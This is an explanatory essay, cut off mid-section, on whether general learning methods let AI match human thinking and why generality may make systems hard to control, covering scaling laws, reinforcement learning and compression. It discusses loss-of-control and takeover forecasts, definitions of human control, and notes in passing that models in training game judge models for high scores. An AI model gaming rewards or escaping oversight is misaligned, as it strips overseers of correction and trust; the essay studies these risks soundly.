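# Why AI systems can match human thinking, and why their generality may make them hard to control

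## What is the argument, and what do its terms mean?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do what people do by thinking, such as translating a letter, playing chess or finding the mistake in a proof. For most of the field's history each machine did one job, but each of the leading systems of the 2020s answers legal questions, writes software and solves problems in mathematics. Some researchers argue that this breadth, together with rising skill, may leave people unable to supervise the systems they build. Their argument has five steps.

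1. Current AI gets its capability from general learning methods. Engineers do not write rules for each task. They let a program adjust itself to examples and feedback, and the results improve with scale, that is, with larger programs, more data and more calculation.
2. These methods already reproduce many human cognitive abilities, including the use of language, multi-step reasoning and the writing of computer code.
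3. No known principle stops them at the human level.
4. Generality (the breadth of different tasks that one system can do) and high capability each make oversight harder. Oversight means people, or tools they trust, checking what a system does and correcting it.
5. Systems that are both general and highly capable may therefore become hard to control.

Whether learning methods improve with scale is an empirical question, which engineers can test by building a larger system and measuring its performance. The claim about human abilities is also mostly empirical, although "reproduce" is ambiguous, because a machine may give the same answers as a person by a quite different process. The claim about reaching the human level is partly philosophical, because it depends on whether a computer can carry out human thinking at all, which no test score can settle. That claim is only that nobody has found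 a barrier, so there could still be an undiscovered one, or a practical limit such as a shortage of data or electricity.

Part of the claim about oversight is close to logic. In *Keep the Future Human*, an essay against building machines that surpass people across the board, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) points out that anyone who could predict every move of a top chess program could also beat it. Since people can't beat it, they can't predict its every move. Researchers need experiments to find out how much this matters outside chess and how far good tools make up for it. The conclusion about control is a forecast, and its strongest form concerns machines that do not exist yet.

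Any step of the argument could be wrong without making the others wrong. Scaling might run out of data or money, but that would not establish a principle that keeps machines below the human level, and another method might pass that level. Machines might think quite unlike people and still be just as hard to oversee, because that difficulty depends on what they do. If machines could not exceed human ability, superior skill would not be a worry, but breadth still would be, because a system of merely human ability that works in every office of a country would take a great deal of supervision. And oversight might become harder every year without ever failing, if the methods of oversight improve as fast.

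People who defend the argument differ widely in how sure they are of it. Leahy, Alfour and colleagues, in *The Compendium*, replace the "may" in the fifth step with "will". They expect machines to outgrow people so far that humanity is powerless to control them, and they expect extinction to follow. One reader who replied to them online did not dispute the forecast of powerful AI, but disputed that loss of control follows from that power. The reader wrote that a small person steers a giant dump truck from its cockpit, and that it is not obvious that a powerful AI would lack a cockpit.

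Most of the argument was in print by 1965. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing, a British mathematician who helped to found computer science, proposed writing a simple "child" program and educating it, partly by reward and punishment, instead of trying to program an adult mind. He expected the teacher to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside" the pupil, and hoped that machines would eventually compete with people in all purely intellectual fields. In a talk from about 1951, he said we should expect machines to take control at some stage, though the scholarly article *Irony with a Point* interprets the passage as partly ironic and aimed at intellectuals afraid for their jobs. Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, rejected the belief that a machine must stay subject to the people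 who made it. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he described a checkers program that could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. He warned that people might react too slowly to stop a fast machine, so they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good extended the argument to machines that surpass people. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, such a machine could design a better one. Good thought it would be the last invention people need make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

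### Networks, models and agents

None of these three writers had a machine with any breadth; Wiener's player knew checkers and nothing else. The breadth came with *neural networks*. A neural network is a program made of many simple adjustable units, whose behaviour comes from training and not from rules that someone wrote by hand. Each unit takes in a few numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes on a number that depends on the total. With three inputs, a unit computes

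f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b),

where the x's are the inputs, f is a simple fixed function, and the w's and b are numbers that can change. One unit does almost nothing. Millions of them in layers, each layer feeding the next, can do a lot. An everyday example is the part of a phone's photo app that finds every picture of a dog: the brightness and colour of each dot in the picture go in at one end, and a probability for the label "dog" comes out at the other.

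The network's adjustable numbers are called *parameters*, or weights. In a very small junk-mail filter, one parameter might set how strongly the word "prize" counts towards marking a message as junk, and a person could see what it meant. Large networks have billions or trillions of parameters, and hardly any of them has such a plain meaning by itself. That is a large part of why their makers find them hard to understand, much as Turing foresaw.

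*Training* means repeatedly making small adjustments to the parameters so that the network scores better on a stated objective. Suppose the junk-mail filter gives a message a 30% chance of being junk, and the recipient presses the "report junk" button. For each parameter, the training procedure calculates whether an increase or a decrease would have raised that 30%, and changes the parameter slightly in that direction. It then moves on to the next message. Engineers write this procedure and choose the objective, but nobody programs the resulting behaviour directly.

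A *language model* is a neural network that developers first train to predict the next piece of text. They then usually train it further on tasks and on feedback about its answers. Phone keyboards use small language models to suggest words, and ChatGPT uses a very large one.

An *agent* is an AI system that takes a sequence of actions towards a goal with little human input between them. Asked for help with flights to Lisbon, an ordinary chatbot replies with a paragraph of advice, while an agent searches the airlines' sites, compares the fares, fills in the forms and pays. Both can use the same language model. Much of the difference comes from what developers connect the model to, such as a browser, a payment card, and a program that returns the result of each action to the model as input for the next.

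### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is a system about as capable as a typical human across most cognitive tasks, and a *superintelligence* is a system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all of them. These definitions follow *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), written mostly at Google DeepMind. The superintelligence it describes would reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spent ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. Other writers define the terms differently. Aguirre reserves "full" AGI for a system that matches or exceeds top experts on essentially every cognitive task, which no single person can do. He also distrusts the phrase "human level" because people differ enormously in any given skill, and a machine can be far above them in one skill and far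 below them in another.

Aguirre therefore breaks AGI into three properties that share its initials. *Autonomy* is independence of action. *Generality* is breadth of scope and the ability to adapt to new tasks. *Intelligence*, in his narrow sense, is competence at cognitive tasks. A system can have any of these without the others. A robot vacuum cleaner has some autonomy but little generality or intelligence. AlphaFold, the DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, is superhuman at that task but can do no others and takes no actions. A driverless car combines autonomy with intelligence in one narrow domain. A chatbot that answers a question and then waits for the next one has generality and intelligence, but a person decides what to do about each answer. Aguirre wrote in March 2025 that only humans had all three at a high level.

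Autonomy lagged at that time, partly because errors compound over long tasks. If a task takes 20 steps, and each step independently succeeds 97% of the time with no chance to repair a mistake, the whole task succeeds with probability 0.97²⁰, or about 54%. With 200 steps, the probability falls to 0.2%. A system that is excellent at single questions can therefore be useless as an agent. But modest gains in reliability also bring large gains in autonomy. At 99.9% per step, the 200-step task succeeds about 82% of the time. Agents that notice and correct their own errors succeed even more often.

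The gap has narrowed a good deal since then. Genewein and colleagues' examples of what current AI has done include converting a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and autonomously finding nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system and drafting repairs.

The five steps mention generality and capability but not autonomy, yet the conclusion depends on autonomy too. A system that only answers questions can do harm only if somebody acts on its answers, and that person can decide not to. Aguirre relies on this point when he proposes that very capable AI tools can stay under human control as long as their makers avoid combining high levels of autonomy, generality and capability. It is doubtful that makers will hold back, since an assistant that finishes a job is worth more to a customer than one that gives advice about it, and Aguirre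 describes the large companies as already turning towards autonomous agents. The argument therefore assumes, without saying so, that people will keep handing over actions to AI systems as well as thinking.

### Capability, alignment and control

Three more terms are easy to confuse. *Capability* is what a system can do when given a task, regardless of what it is inclined to do. *Alignment* is how well its aims and behavior match what its developers and users intend. *Control* is people's ability to predict, limit, correct and stop the system, whether or not it is aligned.

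If an AI system is compared to an accountant, capability is skill with the books and alignment is honesty. Control is the audit, the second signature on large payments and the employer's power to dismiss the accountant. An honest accountant whom nobody audits is aligned but uncontrolled. A dishonest one who needs a second signature to move any money is under control, at least while the person signing can follow the books. The second signature gives less protection if the accountant is much cleverer than that person, and the worry is that more capable AI systems will be harder to control for the same reason.

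The forum post *Separating the "control problem" from the "alignment problem"* predicts that tools of control will be of little use against systems far beyond human ability, so people may have to accept aligned machines that they cannot really control. A system also has to be aligned with someone. Aguirre contrasts an obedient system, which does what its user wants, with a "sovereign" one, which acts on its own judgment of the general good and may refuse orders. Building an obedient system would bring people much closer to control, but they would not control a sovereign system even if it were perfectly benevolent.

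A later essay, Aguirre's *Control Inversion* (2025), defines "meaningful human control" by five abilities. With an AI agent that buys supplies for a hospital, they would look like this:

- Comprehension: the staff can find out why the agent placed an order and what it is likely to do next.
- Changing goals: they can switch it from the lowest price to the fastest delivery.
- Setting limits on behaviour: they can forbid it to spend above a certain sum, and the limit holds.
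- Overriding decisions: they can cancel a particular order.
- Emergency shutdown: they can stop the agent altogether, at once.

Aguirre requires all five for control and argues that nobody could have them over a superintelligence. Control over present systems already falls short of this standard. He says people are not much better at reading the inside of a neural network than at discerning thoughts by looking into a brain, although they can usually change a chatbot's instructions or switch it off. It is therefore more useful to ask how much of each ability people have than whether they have control.

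Two people who agree on every fact about a machine could still disagree about whether they have lost control of it, because definitions of control differ. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) treats comprehension, instruction and control as three separate human capabilities. It defines control as the ability to keep or regain hold of a situation when understanding and ordinary instructions have failed, and the clearest example is pulling the plug. A system that nobody understands but anybody can unplug is under control by this definition but not by Aguirre's.

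Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, argue that much of the literature never defines what people would lose. They define control, without referring to the machine, as people's ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This ability comes in degrees and differs between groups of people, and AI far below superintelligence can reduce it without gaining control of anything. A city might keep all five of Aguirre's abilities over its traffic software and still lose control in this sense if switching the software off left it unable to get an ambulance across town.

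## Where does the capability of current AI systems come from?

The argument starts from the claim that AI systems get their abilities from general learning methods and gain more abilities as they are scaled up. For example, a company might start with a network of 70 billion parameters, all set to random numbers. At this stage, the network answers any question with gibberish. The abilities of the finished agent come from several rounds of training and from the software that the company later puts around the network.

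### Predicting the next word

The company collects a vast amount of text and cuts it into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. The network takes in a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Suppose the text is "She filled the kettle and put it on the stove", and the network has everything except the last word. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the blank network gives each about the same chance, 0.002%. Late in training the probabilities might look like this (the numbers are made up):

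- stove: 40%
- table: 25%
- counter: 15%
- all other tokens together: 20%

The penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the right word. Here it is −ln 0.40, or 0.92. For the blank network it was −ln 0.00002, or 10.8. The penalty would be zero if the network gave "stove" a probability of 100%, and 13.8 if it gave "stove" a chance of one in a million, so confident mistakes lead to large penalties.

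A single parameter might have the value 0.500. The training procedure calculates how the penalty would change if that number were slightly different. If an increase of 0.01 would raise the probability of "stove" from 40% to 40.4%, and so cut the penalty by about 0.01, the penalty falls at a rate of about 1 per unit of increase. The procedure multiplies this rate by a small step size chosen by the engineers, say 0.001, and moves the parameter from 0.500 to 0.501. That change alone raises the probability of "stove" to about 40.04%. The procedure adjusts the other parameters in the same pass, usually after averaging over a large batch of text, and then moves on to the next batch.

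Researchers call the average penalty the *loss* and this stage *pretraining*. Pretraining gives the model most of its knowledge of language and the world, because facts, styles and patterns of argument all help to predict text (the next section explains why this knowledge is so broad). But a pretrained model only continues text. Given a question, it may produce five more questions, like those on an exam paper. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers, and on judgments about which of two answers is better, until it responds like an assistant.

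### Practice on problems with checkable answers

A model trained on examples of good answers learns to imitate people's solutions, so it has little chance of finding better ones. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces its own attempts, which are scored, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Scoring is reliable and takes few resources when a program can do it, as with mathematics problems that have known results or software that must pass a set of tests.

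The Chinese company DeepSeek described this method in detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025). The company started from a pretrained model and sampled 16 answers to each question. A simple rule checked the final answer and the layout, but nothing graded the reasoning. Suppose that 4 of the 16 answers are right and score 1, while the rest score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The procedure subtracts the average from each score and divides by the standard deviation, so a right answer counts +1.73 and a wrong one −0.58. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the right answers and lowers the probability of those in the wrong ones. If all 16 answers are right, or all 16 are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that question, so the useful questions are those the model can already answer correctly some of the time.

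During training, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school pupils, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Part of the gain came late in training, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer. The model's answers also became much longer, although the training did not reward length, and it began to check its work and try other approaches when one failed. After this training, the model mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning and was weak at ordinary writing, so DeepSeek added rounds of training on example conversations and on scores from other models it had trained to judge helpfulness and safety. It did not use such models to score the reasoning problems, because a model in training tends to find ways to get high scores from them without solving the problem.

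Researchers disagree about whether this stage creates new abilities or makes existing ones more dependable. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared a 14-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. They sampled 16 answers to each of 240 questions and sorted them by approach. After training, the model used an average of 2.66 approaches per question, down from 3.24. But 12.7% of its answers used an approach that didn't appear in any of the 16 earlier answers to the same question. These approaches may not have been new to the model, since 16 samples can easily miss a rare one.

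They also counted how many problems a model solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. In mathematics, the trained model usually did better on a single attempt but worse over 1,024, which suggests that it had narrowed its range. On a puzzle called BoxNet, which the original model hardly ever solved, the success rate rose from 3.8% to 9.9% for one attempt and from 34% to 51% for 1,024. Cheng and colleagues prove in a simplified model that changing only how often a system picks each strategy can produce both patterns. Much of what this stage adds is therefore probably reliability, which matters because errors compound quickly over a long task.

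### Longer reasoning, tools and memory

A standard language model does roughly the same amount of calculation for every token it produces, about two arithmetic operations per parameter. The 70-billion-parameter model therefore uses about 140 billion operations to produce a one-token answer. If it first writes out 5,000 tokens of working, it uses about 5,000 times as many operations with the same parameters, and each line of working becomes input for the next. Reinforcement learning makes this extra working useful by favouring the kinds of working that end in right answers.

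OpenAI released the first of these "reasoning models" in September 2024. Since then, the best models have gained 14 points a year on a capability index that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many tests, compared with 6 for models without this kind of reasoning. The comparison can't separate the effect of the training from that of the longer answers, but together they clearly made a large difference.

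DeepSeek-R1 still could not use tools. To turn our model into an agent, the company writes an ordinary program that carries out the model's requests. If the checkout page of an online shop stops working, for example, the model writes a command to run the shop's tests. The program runs it and adds the error message to the model's input. The model then writes a correction to one file, and the program saves it and runs the tests again. This repeats until the tests pass. A tool can also make up for a weakness of the network, as a calculator does by getting long multiplication right every time.

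Models also need help with memory. Their parameters stay fixed once training ends, so they learn nothing lasting from the tasks they do afterwards, and they can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Developers therefore store notes and documents outside the model and put relevant passages back into its input. An agent on a long job can write down what it has tried and look it up later. Like a diary, these notes are a good substitute for memory, but they don't make the model more skilled. Genewein and colleagues report a fairly broad consensus that current methods are not enough for AGI, and they list learning on the job among the things still missing.

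The share of training costs that comes after pretraining has grown quickly. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) report in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* that DeepSeek's reinforcement learning run took 100,000 hours of processor time, only 3.75% of the compute used for pretraining. By 2026, according to Genewein and colleagues, the stages after general pretraining had started to cost as much as pretraining or more.

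### What size and data buy

How much better does a model get if the company makes it bigger? A *scaling law* is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, that answers this question for the loss. The standard form is

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

- L is the loss after pretraining.
- N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in training.
- E is the floor. Text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect predictor could not know whether the kettle went on the stove or the table.
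- A/Nᵅ is the extra loss that comes from having a network of limited size. It shrinks as N grows.
- B/Dᵝ is the extra loss that comes from training on a limited amount of text. It shrinks as D grows.
- A, B, α and β are constants, which researchers choose, along with E, so that the formula fits their measurements.

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) gives the values E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. For Chinchilla, a 2022 model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the size term is 0.081 and the data term is 0.075, so the predicted loss is 1.97. The table compares Chinchilla with Gopher, an earlier model that took about as much compute to train, and with a hypothetical model twice Chinchilla's size trained on twice as much text.

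| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |
| Chinchilla, doubled | 140 billion | 2.8 trillion | 0.064 | 0.058 | 1.94 |

Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so the model with both doubled takes four times as much compute, and its loss is only 0.03 lower. The typical probability given to the right token rises from 13.9% to 14.4%, and would be 16.2% at the loss floor. Small differences in loss can still go with large differences in what a model gets right. The predicted loss gap between Gopher and Chinchilla is just as small, but Chinchilla beat Gopher by more than 7 percentage points on a broad set of exam questions.

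Gopher was so short of data because of earlier advice. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) had shown that loss falls along smooth curves, some spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. They concluded that extra compute should go mainly into larger networks. For ten times the compute, they recommended a network 5.5 times as large but only 1.8 times as much text. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) trained over 400 models and found that network size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion. They built Chinchilla to test this.

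Besiroglu and colleagues found that the program used to fit the Chinchilla formula had stopped too early and that the published constants were rounded too coarsely. Those constants imply about 70 training tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself used 20. The corrected constants give about 20, which remains the usual rule of thumb. Many developers now deliberately use far more tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the rule gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but a smaller model trained on much more data is cheaper to run.

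### Do the laws still hold?

The standard formula describes pretraining loss to within a few percent. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested it on two large sets of training runs, one of their own at Meta and one from another research group. Within the range of sizes used for the fit, the formula was off by about 0.8%. For runs well beyond that range, it was off by 2.5% on one set and 5.2% on the other. They attribute the problem to the formula simply adding its terms for network size and data, which implies that extra data helps a small network exactly as much as a large one. Letting the terms interact, by raising their sum to a fitted power, reduced the 5.2% error to 0.7%, but the 2.5% error only to 2.3%.

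An error of 2.5% on a loss of 1.97 is about 0.05, which is more than the benefit of quadrupling the compute in the table. Because the curve is so flat, a small error in the predicted loss becomes a large error in the compute needed to reach it. To work out how large, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, fitted the standard formula to four published sets of training runs in the usual way, then searched for other constants that matched the data at least as well. When they extended the curves to 300 times the largest compute in the data, equally good fits gave estimates of the compute needed for the same loss that differed by a factor of 14 in the best case and 146 in the worst. Some of the spread comes from sloppy fitting, which better software can fix, but they still found a 75-fold difference with near-perfect fits to artificial data.

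Very small experiments were considered even less reliable, but in *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) recovered a clean scaling law from models of 4 to 34 million parameters. They had to try 256 combinations of training settings, such as the step size, at each scale. With only 4 or 16 combinations, they saw no law. Small models are much more sensitive to these settings than larger ones, which also helps to explain why Kaplan and Hoffmann, who chose their settings differently, reached different conclusions.

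Long extrapolations from scaling laws would be easier to trust if we knew why the laws exist. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, made progress in explaining the role of data. They measured how quickly the statistical link between two tokens fades with distance, and how much each additional token of context reduces uncertainty about the next one. From these two measurements alone they predicted how fast loss falls with more data, and experiments on two collections of text matched their prediction. The general cause of the laws remains unsettled. A common explanation is that they come from similar power-law patterns in the text itself, but Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, also obtained scaling laws from networks trained on random walks with no such pattern in the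 data.

Reinforcement learning has a curve of another shape. Its usual measure is the share of problems solved, which can't exceed 100%. Khatri and colleagues fitted it with

share solved = start + (ceiling − start) / (1 + (H/C)ˢ),

where C is the compute spent, H is the compute at which half the total gain has arrived, and s sets how steep the climb is. Progress is slow at first, then fast, and then it levels off. From the first 50,000 processor-hours of one run they predicted the next 50,000 closely. The ceiling belongs to the particular training method and not to the problems, since a more precise number format in one layer of the network moved it from 52% to 61%. Cheng and colleagues tried similar curves at up to nearly twice the compute used for the fit. The predictions were good for mathematics, which the models had practised, and shakier for coding and planning.

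The scaling law is consistent with the disappointment many people felt about GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recalls that headlines had already declared scaling dead the previous autumn. The law doesn't imply that customers will find a tenfold increase in pretraining worth the price, so companies can lose interest in larger pretraining runs even while it holds, especially if reinforcement learning offers more for the same money.

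### More compute or better ideas?

Each improvement in loss takes a multiple of the previous compute, so the laws matter in practice mainly because compute has grown very fast. Genewein and colleagues split the growth of the past decade into three factors. The compute that a dollar buys has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year, and spending on hardware by about 2.5. Algorithms have also improved, so that each year a given result takes about a third of the calculation it took the year before, which is equivalent to having 3 times the hardware. The researchers call the combined quantity *effective compute*. It grows by a factor of 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25 a year, which they round down to 10. In the formula above, ten times the compute, divided evenly between parameters and text, removes about a third of the loss above the floor.

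They regard 10 as a cautious figure but stress that the errors in the three factors multiply. The factor for algorithms is hard to estimate. One estimate they cite is 6 instead of 3, which would double the yearly rate and make the forecast 32 times higher after five years. The spending factor depends on investors' willingness to keep paying. The later section on ceilings covers whether the growth can last.

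Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks compute has mattered more than anything else. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argues from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use growing compute end up far ahead of methods built on researchers' knowledge of a subject. The program that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of phonemes and the human vocal tract. Sutton says that building in knowledge helps at first and satisfies researchers, but that progress then levels off and the built-in knowledge even impedes it. He recommends that researchers build in only the means of discovery, which are search and learning.

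Genewein and colleagues object that brute-force search alone fails in almost every serious domain, including chess. A typical chess position allows about 35 moves, so a program that tries everything needs 35 × 35, or over a thousand, times as much compute to look ahead by one more move for each player. Chess programs became strong by dropping unpromising lines early and by estimating who is ahead without playing the game out. Learning also needs built-in assumptions. Sutton acknowledges that modern vision networks keep the idea of convolution, which builds in the assumption that an edge or an ear looks the same wherever it appears in the picture.

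I. J. Good's point that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity fits this objection well, because the estimate for algorithms, 3 times a year, is twice the estimate for hardware. Ideas clearly matter, but the bitter lesson still holds in a narrower form. Ideas that make search or learning more efficient on any subject tend to stay useful, while hand-coded knowledge of one subject tends to lose its value. Khatri and colleagues saw something close to this in reinforcement learning, where some methods that looked better on a small compute budget fell behind on a large one. The narrower claim is enough for the argument about risk, because it means that developers can keep improving a system across many subjects without first understanding how people do any of the tasks.

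### What a scaling law does not predict

Scaling laws are much less informative about whether a model can do useful tasks, such as translating a contract or finding a security flaw, than about its loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examined how scores on 46 tasks from an earlier study changed as pretraining loss fell. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, scores got worse, rose and fell, jumped about, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose sharply. The pattern for a single task could also change with details of the test, such as the number of answer choices. These were fairly small models, so the exact share may not carry over to the largest ones.

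Some of the sudden jumps in capability come from how tasks are scored. Suppose a task asks for a ten-digit number and gives credit only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right 80% of the time succeeds in 11% of cases, while one that gets each digit right 95% of the time succeeds in 60%. The underlying skill can improve gradually while the score rises sharply. Such jumps are still hard to predict, because for most useful tasks nobody knows which smaller steps to measure, as one could measure accuracy per digit here.

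In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on the records of many earlier models to predict accuracy on 66 tasks. Its predictions were off by 2.0 percentage points on average, compared with 3.6 for a standard formula. But this approach needs tasks that already have a test. Lourie and colleagues (2026) rely on evidence that models trained on the same data to the same loss end up with the same abilities, though they grant that it can be hard to know in advance which abilities those are.

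Training after pretraining also improves capability in ways that laws of pretraining loss cannot predict. DeepSeek's model rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on the mathematics competition after its pretraining was over. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites several studies in which models with similar training compute performed very differently because later training had drawn out abilities already latent in some of them.

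The formula includes parameters and tokens but not time, so a forecaster who wants to predict when an ability will arrive must also estimate how fast compute will grow. If compute grows tenfold a year, the 14- to 146-fold disagreement that Mlodozeniec and Frei found leaves one to a little over two years of uncertainty about when models will reach a given loss. The forecaster must still guess what a model with that loss will be able to do.

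## Why can one trained model do so many different tasks?

The company that trains the 70-billion-parameter network never chooses most of the abilities that the network ends up with. Pretraining has a single objective, predicting the next token, and the breadth comes from the variety of the text. To give the right word a high probability, a network needs something different in each of these cases:

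- "The keys to the cabinet" continues with "are", although the nearest noun is singular. This takes grammar.
- "The capital of Australia is" continues with "Canberra", although "Sydney" is the better-known city. This takes a fact.
- "One ticket was £17 and the other £26, so she paid £" continues with "43". This takes arithmetic.
- "Maria hid the parcel before Tom came home, because she wanted it to be a" continues with "surprise". This takes some grasp of what people want.

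A network can greatly reduce its loss by learning cruder statistics, such as which words tend to follow which. Once it has gained all it can from those, its loss falls further only if its parameters come to encode something that functions like knowledge of grammar, geography or addition, or like insight into Maria.

That something doesn't have to copy the process that produced the text, and no language model could hold a simulation of Maria's brain. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few simple rules. An observer with unlimited compute could predict the grid by running the rules. An observer with little compute does better by learning that certain clusters of cells behave like objects that move and interact predictably, even though objects aren't part of the rules. A model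 can therefore learn structure that nobody put into the process that generated its data. "She wants it to be a surprise" is a similar shortcut for predicting people.

### A rule takes less room than a table

Suppose a network has to add any two numbers from 0 to 99. It could store all 10,000 sums in a table of about 10,000 bytes. Or it could store the 100 sums of single digits and a rule to add from right to left and carry, which together take a few hundred bytes. For numbers of up to ten digits, the table would need 10²⁰ entries, or about 500 billion gigabytes, while the digit sums and the rule would stay the same size. They would also give the right answer for pairs that never appeared in training.

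Language models are short of room in the same way. Chinchilla's parameters take up 140 gigabytes, at two bytes each. Its training text came to about 5,600 gigabytes, at roughly four characters per token, so the model could not simply store it all. But a network still has to store some facts one by one, such as the capital of Australia, because no rule derives "Canberra" from the word "Australia".

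Some theory supports the preference for rules. Developers often add a penalty for large parameters during training. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves that, if the penalty has the right strength, the best network under it compresses its training data about as well as the best possible computer program, in the limit of ever more complex tasks. However, training by small steps may not find that network.

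### Prediction and compression

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed in 1948 that good prediction and good compression are two forms of the same skill. The more a receiver expects a message, the fewer bits (0s and 1s) are needed to send it. If a model gives a token probability p, the ideal code for that token is −log₂ p bits long. Encoding "stove" takes 1.3 bits with the trained network, which gave it a 40% chance, and 15.6 bits with the blank network. These are the earlier training penalties, 0.92 and 10.8, converted to bits. Training a network to predict text therefore also trains it to compress text.

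*Arithmetic coding* uses the probabilities to encode the text as a file. The sender divides the line from 0 to 1 among the possible first tokens, giving each a stretch as long as its probability. The sender then keeps the stretch for the actual first token, divides it among the possible second tokens in the same way, and so on. If three tokens have probabilities of 40%, 50% and 25%, the final stretch has length 0.05, and naming a number inside it takes about 4.3 bits before rounding up. The receiver runs the same model, sees which stretch contains the number at each step, and recovers the text exactly.

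Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues tried this with Chinchilla in *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), using a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, greyscale image patches and recorded speech. They gave the model 2,048 bytes at a time, converting the pixels and sound into text characters. The table gives the compressed size as a share of the original. PNG and FLAC are standard formats for images and sound.

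| Compressor | Wikipedia | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip (general-purpose) | 32.3% | 70.7% | 36.4% |
| PNG | 42.9% | 58.5% | 32.2% |
| FLAC | 89.5% | 61.9% | 30.9% |
| Small network trained only on Wikipedia | 17.0% | 215.8% | 228.2% |
| Chinchilla | 8.3% | 48.0% | 21.0% |

Chinchilla was trained on web text, books and code, yet it compressed pictures and sound better than formats that engineers had designed for them. (The paper's abstract gives even better figures, with images compressed to 43.4% of their original size and speech to 16.4%.) The small network, trained only on Wikipedia, more than doubled the size of the images when it was used to compress them.

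The experiment shows that training on text gave Chinchilla something useful for very different data. But these figures leave out the model itself, which the receiver needs to unpack the file. Because Chinchilla is 140 times the size of the data, nobody would use it to compress files this way, and the experiment doesn't show that it is a compact description of photographs.

The idea of testing intelligence by compression is older than these models. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) traces it through a 1999 text-compression test and the Hutter Prize, which has rewarded people for compressing part of Wikipedia since 2006. It also cites *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) as evidence that models tend to do better on other tasks when they compress text better.

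*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that strong compression is a weak test of whether a model has found the program behind its data, since any good general predictor will exploit statistical regularities. Finding those regularities is different from finding the program. A short program generates all the digits of pi, but the digits look patternless, so a compressor that relies on statistical regularities can't compress them. The paper accepts that a network may contain real procedures, but argues that a low loss can't establish this by itself.

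Loss is also a poor guide to how far a model's knowledge will transfer. Finzi and colleagues split the information in a dataset into two parts, given a fixed compute budget. One part is randomness that no model within that budget could predict, as in a list of random passwords. The other part, which they call *epiplexity*, is the structure a model has to absorb to predict the rest. They measured both with networks of up to 160 million parameters. Text had the most structure, followed by chess games. Small photographs had the least, because over 99% of their information was unpredictable detail such as exact pixel values. This helps explain why pretraining on text gives broader abilities than pretraining on images.

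In a chess experiment, Finzi and colleagues trained one model on lists of moves followed by the final board, and another on the final board followed by the moves. The second order is harder, since the model has to work out from the board how the game got there, and by their measure the model learned more structure from it. After some further training, the two models did equally well on chess puzzles, but the model trained on the harder order was clearly better at judging who was ahead. They warn that learning more structure does not guarantee success on a given task, because the structure may be irrelevant to it.

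### Learning a task from the prompt

A trained model can also pick up a task from examples in its *prompt*, the text it receives as input, with no change to its parameters. Researchers call this *in-context learning*. Suppose a furniture shop types in these lines:

> red chair, 3 → CHA-R-3
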